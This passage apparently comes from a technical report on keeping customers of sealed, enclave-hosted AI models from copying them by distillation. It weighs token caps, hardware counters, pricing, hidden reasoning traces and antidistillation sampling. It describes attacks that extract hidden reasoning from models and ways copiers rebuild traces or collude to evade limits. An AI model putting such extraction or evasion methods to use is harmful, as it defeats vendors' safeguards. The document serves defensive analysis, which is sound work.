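| DeepSeek-R1 | Blackwell, alone | 30,000 | 2.6 billion | 3 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | H800, writing only, in a group of 18 | 14,800 | 1.28 billion | 6 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | H20, writing only, in a pair | 4,670 | 403 million | 20 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | B300, alone, 64 requests at once | 2,073 | 179 million | 45 days |
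| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | B200, alone, 32 requests at once | 912 | 79 million | 102 days |

One server would therefore take between a few days and a few months. The last two rows come from fairly light loads, and the machines could probably generate text faster with more requests in the queue. Software updates also change throughput. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that throughput for DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose fivefold between April and June 2026 on the same type of GPU. A vendor therefore can't rely on a large model being slow, and it should set any limit in tokens, not as a share of the machine's capacity.

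vLLM, another open project for running models, reports 2,200 tokens a second with a DeepSeek model on each H200, the GPU in Google's sealed server. That makes 17,600 for eight, although the figure again comes from many servers working together. Google does not publish the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so outsiders can't say how fast its sealed server is.

### How low a cap would have to be

To stretch 8 billion tokens over a year, the vendor would have to cap output at about 22 million tokens a day. That is 1.7% of what DeepSeek's 2025 servers could produce but 12% of what Spheron measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the cap takes away a smaller share of a slower server's capacity.

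The cap also depends heavily on the assumed training set. The table below shows the cap for different numbers and lengths of examples. The agent records and their length are guesses, and the length counts only the text the model writes, not what its tools return.

| Training set | Total tokens | Time at 14,800 a second | Time at 2,073 a second | Daily cap that stretches it over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
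| 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens | 10 million | 11 minutes | 80 minutes | 27,000 |
| 59,000 examples of 10,000 tokens | 590 million | 11 hours | 3.3 days | 1.6 million |
| 800,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 800 million | 15 hours | 4.5 days | 2.2 million |
| 100,000 agent records of 30,000 tokens | 3 billion | 2.3 days | 17 days | 8.2 million |
| 800,000 examples of 10,000 tokens | 8 billion | 6.3 days | 45 days | 22 million |
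| 1.2 million examples of 10,000 tokens | 12 billion | 9.4 days | 67 days | 33 million |

The top two rows correspond to the s1 training set and the larger pool it came from. Under a cap of 22 million tokens a day, a customer could collect the whole pool in 27 days. To make collecting even the 1,000 s1 examples take a year, the vendor would have to limit the server to fewer than three long answers a day, and nobody would buy such a server. Volume limits can work only against the large sets in the lower rows.

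### What honest customers use

A limit of 22 million tokens a day is generous for short documents. If a claims letter takes 500 tokens, an insurer could generate 44,000 letters a day. If the model also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each letter, and the program counts those tokens, the number falls to about 2,100.

Spread evenly over 24 hours, the cap comes to 254 tokens a second. Each user of DeepSeek's service received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so the capped server could supply about a dozen people at a time. A machine with eight large GPUs can serve far more, so its owner would be paying for hardware that mostly sat idle.

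The heaviest business users need far more than this. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports that nearly 500 cloud customers have each processed more than a trillion tokens, and The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* gives the period as the past year. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported 330 such customers, 35 of which had passed 10 trillion. A trillion tokens a year is 2.7 billion a day, which probably includes prompts. In DeepSeek's service, about 22% of all tokens were output. If the same share applies, a trillion-token customer receives about 590 million output tokens a day, or 27 times the cap.

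Many other companies would never reach the limit. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that more than 9,000 organizations had processed over 10 billion tokens. If an organization processed 10 billion tokens in one year, that would be roughly 6 million output tokens a day. On the same assumptions, the cap would start to restrict a company at about 37 billion tokens a year. But companies that use less than that are the least likely to buy a dedicated server, unless the law or their own rules require them to keep their data on site.

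Usage per person varies too much for a vendor to set the limit per employee. According to OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work*, the top tenth of firms by usage now generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January 2026. Agents account for much of the growth. By June, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was producing 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT at business customers. A limit that seemed ample in January could stop a software team's work by summer.

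### Why the same idea protects weights better

The idea of limiting outgoing data comes from efforts to stop the theft of weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a developer might cap the total data leaving its servers so tightly that even an attacker with full control of them could not get the weights out. Ordinary service could continue because text takes up far less space than weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts a frontier model's weights at hundreds of gigabytes or more, and says such limits are part of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, one of the company's security levels.

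A token of English text takes about four bytes, so the set of 8 billion tokens is about 32 gigabytes. The published weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro take up 1,561 gigabytes, about 49 times as much. The ratio is probably higher for larger closed models. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* uses an estimate of 6 trillion parameters for a model the size of Claude Fable. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of such a model would take up 3,000 gigabytes.

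Suppose a server running Kimi K3.1 Pro may send out only about 0.7 gigabytes a day, which is as much text as it can generate at the speed Spheron measured. A thief smuggling out the weights under that limit would need six years. Someone copying the model by training on its outputs could collect the 8 billion tokens in 45 days, because the text the server sends out in normal service is also the training data. Lowering the limit would slow the thief and the copier equally, but it would also slow service for honest customers.

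This protects the weights better on a single server than on a large hosted service. DeepSeek's 168 billion tokens in a day amount to about 670 gigabytes of text. Its model had 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so the service sent out about as much data in a day as the model contains.

A hosted vendor can enforce the limit with a separate network device, which keeps working even if an attacker controls the servers. With a sealed model, the customer owns the network around the enclave, so the enclave's own program has to enforce the limit, and anyone who broke into the enclave would also be able to remove it.

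### Counting inside the enclave

On a connected server, the vendor can keep the count. The enclave requests an allowance from the vendor's key service, say a million tokens, and requests another once the model has generated that many. The vendor has to grant tokens in advance because a report sent afterwards may come too late. Google's server can run for 30 minutes after losing contact, and at 14,800 tokens a second it would generate 27 million tokens in that time, more than the daily cap.

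An offline server has to keep its own count. The enclave's memory is lost when the power goes off, so the program must save the running total, and the only disk available belongs to the customer. Encryption prevents the customer from editing the saved total, but the customer could still replace today's encrypted file with last month's, which is equally genuine. Security researchers call this a rollback attack. In a related attack, cloning, the customer starts two enclaves from the same saved file, and each allows the full quota.

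The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a piece of protected hardware whose value can only go up. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a system that uses one sparingly. When the program starts, it compares the version number in its saved file with the hardware counter. If both are at 41, it raises the counter to 42 and begins work. The file still has 41, so a second copy that tries to start from it finds a mismatch and exits. When the program shuts down properly, it updates the file to 42 so that it can start again. A file from last month fails the same check because its number is lower than the counter's.

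Counters have practical drawbacks. *CRISP* (2024) notes that the ones built into some Intel processors were too slow and too limited in use to be practical. Those in Trusted Platform Modules, the security chips found in most servers, are also slow and wear out fairly quickly. A protected memory area in some flash storage lasts longer. Crashes are also a problem. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that if a server fails after the counter has gone up but before the program has saved its file, the program can't tell the crash from an attack. An honest customer could lose access to the model because of a power cut.

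A token quota could avoid much of this by using the hardware counter as the meter. Each step of the counter could stand for a million tokens, with the program raising the counter by one before it starts each new million. The counter would then hold the total, so the saved file would no longer matter. After a crash, the customer would lose at most the unused part of one million-token block, which is less than 5% of a daily cap of 22 million. Two copies of the program on the same machine would use up the same quota. The counter would go up only about 8,000 times a year, so wear would be less of a concern.

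The licence would have to name a particular counter, or the customer could start again from zero on another machine. This creates work when hardware fails, because moving to a new server requires the help of a trusted party, as *Rollback and Forking Detection* points out. In *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), the new machine's counter starts at zero and the program adds the old machine's total as an offset. If the offset doesn't load correctly, the program stops.

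The customer might also reinstall an older version of the enclave's program, perhaps one with a known flaw or a higher limit. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) treats this as a separate attack, which the system has to block by recording the latest approved version. On a connected server, the vendor's key service can block the attack by refusing the key to any program with an outdated fingerprint. Most of this research concerns small programs or small devices, so a vendor would have to test how well these defenses work for a whole virtual machine with eight GPUs.

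With a reliable counter, the vendor can choose among several caps. A daily cap slows collection, but it also needs a clock that the customer can't reset, and it disrupts honest customers whose work comes in bursts, such as an insurer after a storm. A yearly quota for each licence allows for bursts, but lets a copier collect the year's allowance in one week. Only a cap over the model's whole lifetime firmly limits the size of the training set. But it hurts loyal customers most, because a model they depend on would stop permanently after a certain number of tokens.

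### What a limit can't stop

A limit per licence fails if several licence holders cooperate. Ten holders who each generate 22 million tokens a day can combine their files and have 8 billion tokens in about five weeks. The vendor can apply one limit to a whole corporate group, but a large group then gets the same allowance as a small company. Evading the limit this way costs more with sealed servers than with hosted services, because each extra licence requires another expensive machine. But the vendor cannot tell from token counts that two unrelated companies are cooperating.

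The customer can also collect outputs slowly. A company that expects to need claims letters for ten years can spend the first year or two collecting answers from its ordinary work. An insurer that sends 5,000 letters a day, each 500 tokens long, uses 2.5 million tokens, about a ninth of the cap, and has 10,000 examples after two days. In the experiments described earlier, about this many examples were enough to make narrow copies. The insurer has to keep copies of its letters anyway, so a ban on saving the outputs would be hard to write into the contract.

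A limit works better against copying the model's general abilities, because the customer would have to use tokens on subjects its business doesn't need, such as chemistry, law and programming. A cap close to the business's needs would leave few tokens for this. To set such a cap, the vendor would have to know those needs quite well, and it would have to raise the cap whenever the business grew.

### Charging for volume

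A price per token works more gradually than a cap, and the same counter can meter it. Collecting outputs is currently cheap. Spheron measured $6.65 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented hardware, or about $53,000 for 8 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives $0.30 per million tokens, prompts included, for requests with eight times as much input as output. That is $2.70 per million output tokens, or about $22,000 for 8 billion. These figures are for running public models and exclude the vendor's licence fee. For a customer with a flat licence, the extra cost is lower.

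To make the 8 billion tokens cost a million dollars, the vendor would have to charge $125 per million. A customer that processes a trillion tokens a year would then pay about $27 million a year for its output. Honest heavy users would bear more of the burden than a copier because they would pay every year and the copier only once. A high price also makes copying more attractive, since using the copy incurs no charge per token. The vendor could charge more per token as volume grows, but colluding customers could split the work to stay in the cheapest price band.

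In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) propose that the service make a user's computer solve a puzzle before it answers each query. The puzzle gets harder the more the user seems to be learning about the model. The computer has to find a string of characters that, when added to the service's own text and put through a standard scrambling function (a hash), gives a result that starts with $k$ zeros in binary. This takes about $2^k$ attempts on average, while the service can check a solution in one.

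Dziedzic and colleagues set the difficulty by training 50 to 250 separate models on the vendor's data and having them vote on each query. When the models disagree, the true answer reveals more, and the user's running total rises faster. The required solving time is $a^x$, where $x$ is the difference between the user's total and that of a typical honest user after the same number of queries. They set $a$ at 1.0075 so that an honest user's total time would at most double. These are some of their results for a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories with 95.6% accuracy.

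| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| A copier with photographs of other things | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 23,921 seconds | 64.0% |
| A copier with photographs of the right kind | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The copier with unsuitable photographs needed 161 times as long. The copier with suitable photographs waited only 24% longer. That copier also trained on 8,000 further photographs without labels and made by far the best copy. An insurer that copies a sealed model with its own claims is in the second copier's position. Honest customers whose work is unusual would bear the burden. The method would also be hard to use for language models, because a vendor can't train dozens of large models to set puzzles.

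Dziedzic and colleagues also consider users who collude or split their queries among fake accounts. They argue that each account would still have to solve its own puzzles. They suggest setting the difficulty of each query's puzzle separately, so that splitting queries doesn't reduce the total work, but leave testing this to future work. They also mention an alternative that would use less energy, in which secure hardware certifies that the user has waited for a set time. A sealed server already has secure hardware, and its program can delay the answer itself. A puzzle would therefore have no advantage over a speed limit, which the vendor can enforce without wasting electricity.

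### Replacing the model often

A vendor could also replace its models more often, so that each one is worth copying for less time. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has signalled that new models will arrive almost monthly, according to The Next Web. If the vendor replaced a sealed model every 90 days and capped output at 22 million tokens a day, a copier could collect about 2 billion tokens from each version. That would still be enough for any of the three smallest sets in the table above. A student can also learn from the answers of successive versions, so the copier doesn't have to start again with each release.

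Short lifetimes help more by making slow collection less useful. If public models stay about three months behind the best closed ones, a copier that spends a year collecting outputs under a cap may by then be able to download a better model than the one it was copying. This works only if the vendor puts recent models on its customers' servers. A short lifetime also matters less to an insurer whose letters stay much the same, because the insurer can stop collecting once its copy is good enough.

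Frequent replacement would burden both customers and the vendor. A hospital may have to test each version before its staff can use it, and software built around one model may behave differently with the next. If the server is offline, the vendor has to deliver the new model physically, for example by sending a technician, and the old version needs a built-in expiry date.

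## Whether hiding the reasoning prevents copying

A vendor that can't limit how many answers a customer collects can try to make each answer less useful for training. Vendors of hosted models mostly do this by withholding the reasoning trace. A sealed model seems well suited to this defense because it generates its traces inside the enclave, and the enclave's program controls what comes out. But the customer still has to receive an answer, and a copier may be able to infer a usable trace from it.

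### Why copiers want the trace

A model's final answer usually leaves out most of its reasoning, including false starts and corrections. OpenAI warns that someone who extracts the reasoning trace can learn things that aren't in the final answer and use them to reproduce the model's capabilities.

Traces are also long, so each one gives a student model thousands of tokens to learn from. A set of DeepSeek-R1 traces used in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) averaged about 6,100 tokens each.

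Anthropic measured the difference on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and 许 reports the scores in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%, which means it failed 44% more often. That is still a high score for a student that never saw the full reasoning. Without the student's score before this training, we can't tell how much of either result came from Claude.

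OpenAI ran a similar comparison in coding and defensive security work and described the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, and that the advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI presents this as a safety problem because skills that help defend a computer system can also help someone attack one.

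Both tests involve hard, multi-step tasks. An insurer that copies a sealed model to write claims letters needs the reasoning traces less, because the student model can learn what to produce from the letters themselves.

### How vendors withhold it

The simplest way to hide a model's reasoning is to return only the answer. Many vendors add a summary so that users can follow roughly what the model did. Zhang and colleagues found that the summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of 592 tokens, about a quarter the length of the hidden traces. A vendor could also release traces altered to spoil training, but the large vendors have mostly withheld their traces instead.

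In a long conversation, the model may have to use its earlier reasoning to continue a task, even if that reasoning is hidden from the customer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes an interface that returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software stores and sends back with the next request. Claude can then use the reasoning, but the customer cannot read it.

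Encrypting the reasoning does not guarantee that it stays hidden, because the model receives the decrypted text and may repeat it. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning through OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own APIs.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. O’Shei reports that if someone edits an earlier message, the interface discards the reasoning that followed. Classifiers also check what the model sends to outside tools, in case it includes hidden reasoning.

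In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. To obtain 1,000 traces, the size of the s1 training set, a copier would need about 1,900 attempts against the older model and about 500,000 against the newer one. Making that many attempts on a hosted service would give the vendor many chances to notice.

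*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, points out that the 0.2% is an average over OpenAI's internal tests. An average can hide one method that works much more often than the rest, and a copier would use that one. The tests also cover only the attacks that OpenAI thought to try. They measure whether an attacker can get the protected reasoning, so they can't show whether a student model could learn the same skill from the visible output.

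### What Anthropic changed, and at what cost

A month earlier, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence suggests its new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. According to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company measures this data in reasoning tokens, and distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them.

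Some of the reduction comes from what Anthropic calls preserved thinking. The interface checks that a thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. On several of the newest models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can have Claude read it. A two-stage classifier also blocks attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and reportedly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests by mistake. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack.

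The 90 to 99 percent reduction is hard to interpret because Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognizes. The harvesting it detects would also fall if copiers moved to another company's model, as the October reports about GPT-6 Astra describe. Even a large reduction can leave a useful training set. If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges shrank by 99 percent, 230,000 would remain.

Preserved thinking can cause problems for honest developers. Many programs shorten old conversations to save space, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through a task, and these programs can fail until their developers rewrite them. A developer can instead have the interface drop the affected blocks, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning, which Anthropic warns can greatly increase the number of output tokens. Anthropic introduced the change in stages, applying it to every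 account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 but only to accounts opened since the end of August 2026 on slightly older models.

Anthropic also resumed charging for blocked requests in September, to make repeated attempts expensive. A company that sends 100,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to 100 blocked by mistake and pay for each one. Anthropic accepts that this affects some legitimate users. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and that vendors have a financial reason to do nothing because distillers are paying customers. It also concedes that its defenses could achieve little if other vendors don't adopt similar ones, because copiers would go wherever protection is weakest.

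### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a copier needs the real trace. They trained a separate model on public reasoning traces to write a plausible trace from a question, its answer and, if available, a summary. They call this trace inversion. They judge the rebuilt trace, which may differ from what the teacher wrote, by whether a student learns from it.

They first used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. R1's traces are public, which allowed a comparison between real traces and rebuilt ones. To imitate a copier with no access to a strong reasoning model, they trained the inversion model on traces from a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MATH500 consists of competition mathematics, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

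| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% | 18.2% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers | 66.4% | 29.7% | 44.8% | 16.3% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers and summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 24.2% |
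| R1's real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

On JEEBench, training on real traces raised Qwen's score by 15.4 points, and training on rebuilt ones raised it by 8.0, about half as much. The proportion was similar for Llama on MATH500. Qwen's results on MATH500 are not very informative, because it scored 71.2% before any training and even the real traces barely helped. When the inversion model had no summaries to work from, Qwen's gain on JEEBench shrank to 1.4 points. A vendor that stops returning summaries may therefore gain real protection, at least against a copier whose other models are weak.

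The second teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its traces. Here the inversion model learned from R1's traces, which are of much higher quality.

| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
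| Traces rebuilt from answers | 71.8% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 16.6% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |
| R1's own traces, without GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
| (GPT-5.4 mini itself) | 91.4% | 85.1% | 91.4% | 85.1% |

Training on rebuilt traces raised Llama's MATH500 score by 10.3 points, from 42.1% to 52.4%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to the teacher. Qwen closed about a quarter of its gap on each test. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that Llama scored only 16.4% when trained on answers and summaries, but that comparison makes the gain from rebuilt traces look larger because training on the summaries had damaged the student.

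Training on R1's own traces did as well or better in three of the table's four columns, so anyone who already had R1 gained little by querying GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the two models being about equally capable, and expect inversion to help most when the hidden teacher is much stronger than any reasoning model the copier has. The vendor of a sealed model would also worry most about that case. In their closest test of it, which used GPT-5.4 mini with the weak inversion model, Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench, only 3.3 points above its score before training.

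With an inversion model based on R1, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%, almost halfway from its untrained score to the teacher's. The researchers estimated that 10,000 queries cost about $173. But in programming, where Anthropic found that full traces make a clear difference, no student trained on rebuilt GPT-5.4 mini traces improved on its untrained score.

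### What further training can make up for

After distillation, a capable copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, as AI developers do with their own models. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that earlier tests, including one that Anthropic published, measured students immediately after they had trained on the teacher's outputs.

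The reason this matters involves a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A student model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail if given one attempt, but it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can reward that success and make it more common, but if the student never succeeds, there is nothing to reward. In the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, distillation did more to widen the range of problems a student could sometimes solve, while reinforcement learning did more to make the student reliable. A reasoning trace may therefore only need to get the student to an occasional right answer, and a rough reconstruction of the trace might do that as well as the original.

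One experiment used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. A weak public model expanded summaries of the teacher's reasoning into longer traces. Immediately after distillation, the student trained on these traces performed worse than one trained on the teacher's original traces. After reinforcement learning, the two students scored essentially the same on two harder mathematics tests, and both beat a student that had skipped distillation. The expanded traces were less effective for easy school mathematics, because training on them sometimes made the student forget more.

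When the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, students trained on expanded summaries again did about as well as students trained on the full traces. Javaheri and colleagues also tested Gemini Flash 3.6 but had no full traces to compare it with. They used very simple reconstructions and expect that better ones exist. Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot had also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

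OpenAI's test seems to contradict this, because exact traces kept their advantage there even after some reinforcement learning. At least two differences between the experiments could explain this. OpenAI compared exact traces with unexpanded summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries first. Students did so badly when trained directly on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries that OpenAI's comparison probably makes hiding the reasoning look more effective than it is. OpenAI also tested coding and security, while Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics. The largest student they trained with reinforcement learning had 3 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same comparison for a large student that works on long tasks with tools.

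Javaheri and colleagues argue that a vendor can't prevent copying by removing still more information. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs its steps, and those steps also teach a student model how to prove things. Hiding the reasoning trace removes only text the customer can do without. Javaheri and colleagues still see some value in summaries, which force a copier to do extra processing and help keep passwords and other private details in the reasoning from leaking.

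Hiding a model's reasoning probably makes copying it more expensive and makes the copy somewhat worse at difficult software work. The evidence doesn't show that it prevents copying, particularly for mathematics and other work that a program can check.

### Keeping the traces inside the enclave

A sealed server could withhold reasoning more completely than a hosted service does. It handles only one customer's conversations, so the enclave's program could keep the reasoning traces in memory and never send them out, even encrypted. A power cut would erase the traces, and storing them during long agent tasks would take up memory that the model also needs. The program would still have to check outgoing text, because the model can repeat its reasoning in an answer.

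Defenses that rely on the vendor monitoring a hosted model don't work on a sealed server. Anthropic can ban an account within two hours and raise the cost of trying again, but the owner of a sealed server can make half a million attempts without the vendor seeing them, and under a flat licence the failed ones cost almost nothing. At 1,000 output tokens each, the attempts would take about nine hours at the speed DeepSeek reported for its servers, or less than three days at the speed Spheron measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

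The enclave's program could respond on its own by counting blocked requests and slowing down or stopping when there are too many, but the threshold would need to be generous. At the 0.1% false alarm rate, a hospital sending 100,000 requests a day could trigger 100 false alarms daily, so a rule that shut the server down after 50 blocked requests would shut it down every day.

Slow updates are a bigger weakness. OpenAI cut its extraction rate within about two months, and a hosted vendor can move all its customers to a better-defended model at once. On a sealed server, a better filter requires a new version of the enclave's program, which a careful customer will want to inspect and test. If the improvement comes from training the model to resist extraction, the vendor has to deliver new weights. The vendor can force the change on a connected server, but an offline one may have to wait for a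 technician's visit. Until the update is installed, any extraction method that works on the server will keep working.

An older model may also be easier to extract reasoning from. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which runs on Google's connected server, predates the defenses that OpenAI and Anthropic described in autumn 2026.

Restricting the subjects a sealed model will discuss could work better than hiding its reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues consider this a sensible defense for dangerous fields, because the vendor then withholds the answer as well as the reasoning trace, as happened when Zhipu queried Claude Fable 5. An insurer rarely needs answers about chemistry or computer intrusion, so the enclave could block them with little harm to the insurer's business. It could not block claims letters, which the insurer does need, so this would not prevent a narrow copy that writes them.

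### The record a customer loses

Hiding reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. O'Shei concedes that a trace isn't always a reliable account of why a model acted, but argues that it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Without it, customers may not notice a problem in time to stop the agent from doing something destructive.

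This objection is stronger for a sealed server than for most hosted services. The buyers include banks and hospitals, which may have to explain a decision months later to a regulator, a court or a patient's family. They can keep the prompts, the answers and the records of tool use, but not the hidden reasoning, such as whether it mentioned a warning in a patient's file and discounted it. A summary of the reasoning helps, but another model may have written it, and the customer can't check it against the original.

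Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for the customer to check its token usage. If hidden reasoning counts toward a token limit or is billed per token, most of what the customer uses or pays for may be text it never sees. The customer could inspect the enclave's source code to confirm that the program counts tokens correctly, but not that the model needed 10,000 tokens of reasoning to write a 500-token letter.

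The enclave could encrypt every trace and write it to the customer's disk, with a key that works only if the customer and the vendor use it together. After an incident, they could open only the relevant traces, which would be too few to be of much use as training data. A monitor inside the enclave could also read each trace as the model writes it and warn the customer when an agent seems to be ignoring its instructions, without showing the text. Neither arrangement would satisfy a customer whose rules require it to review every decision in full. That customer would need all the traces, and would then have the training data the vendor wanted to withhold.

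## Whether altered outputs can spoil the training data

A vendor whose customers need full reasoning traces might try to discourage copying by altering the traces so that people can still use them but a student model trained on them learns little. Researchers call this output perturbation. In the published tests, the gap between how much the altered text helps a reader and how much it helps a student model mostly shrinks as the copier becomes more resourceful.

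### Antidistillation sampling

The best-known method, introduced in *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), changes how the teacher picks each token. The vendor can't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in. For every token the teacher might write next, the method estimates whether training on it would make the proxy better or worse at a chosen task. It then makes the teacher more likely to pick the tokens that would make the proxy worse.

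Checking this directly would take a training step and a new test for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut:

1. Before releasing the model, the vendor measures the proxy's loss on a set of test problems. It computes the gradient $g$, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights $\theta_P$ raises that loss fastest.
2. The vendor makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. This copy is slightly worse at the problems.
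3. While the teacher writes, both copies read the same text and give a log-probability to each possible next token $v$. The difference between them is the token's harm score:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(v) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

4. The teacher, whose weights are $\theta_T$, draws its next token from a changed distribution:

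$$\tilde{p}(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta_T) + \lambda\, \widehat{\Delta}(v)\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the teacher's choices are, as in ordinary sampling. The strength $\lambda$ controls how much the harm score counts, and setting it to zero turns the defense off. The shortcut works because training the proxy on a token that the worsened copy gives a higher probability than the proxy does would push the proxy's weights toward the worsened copy.

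The earlier three-token example shows what the strength setting does. The harm scores here are invented, and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Teacher | Harm score | Released at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Released at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.60 | −1 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| refer | 0.30 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| reject | 0.10 | +1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

"Approve" is still the most likely token at the lower strength, but it is the least likely at the higher strength, so an honest customer would get the wrong word most of the time.

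Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, each of 3 billion parameters. The proxy and the student came from different families, so the test also showed that the damage carried over to a model the vendor had never seen. They compared the method with raising the temperature, which also spoils training data by adding errors to the teacher's outputs. With a higher temperature, the teacher's own accuracy had to fall to 20% before training on its traces left the student worse off than no training, whereas antidistillation sampling had that effect while the teacher still scored 70%.

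Accuracy doesn't measure all of the harm to a reader. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that a defended teacher could switch to another language midway through reasoning about an English question. Other defended traces contain stray words at the start of a paragraph, or repeat one word until the answer reaches its maximum length. A test that checks only the final number counts such a trace as correct, but a bank's auditor would not accept it.

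### Putting the defense in the weights

Antidistillation sampling has to run the proxy alongside the teacher for every token. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the defense into the teacher. It adjusts only the teacher's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each token. The training rewards correct answers and also pushes the teacher's predictions away from those of proxy students. This push applies only to the reasoning, so the final answer should stay the same.

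A 7-billion-parameter teacher's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose by 1.5 points, and its score on a set of science questions fell by 2.4. One small student lost 22.7 points on GSM8K and 39.0 on a test of common sense. The size of these losses is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues describe the comparison student once as distilled from the undefended teacher and once as not distilled at all. The strength setting also needs care, because at about three times the default both the teacher and the student scored near zero.

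The defended reasoning is often readable but full of doubt and needless checking. Less often, it mixes languages and contains disruptive words, though it still ends in the right answer.

### Rewriting traces after the fact

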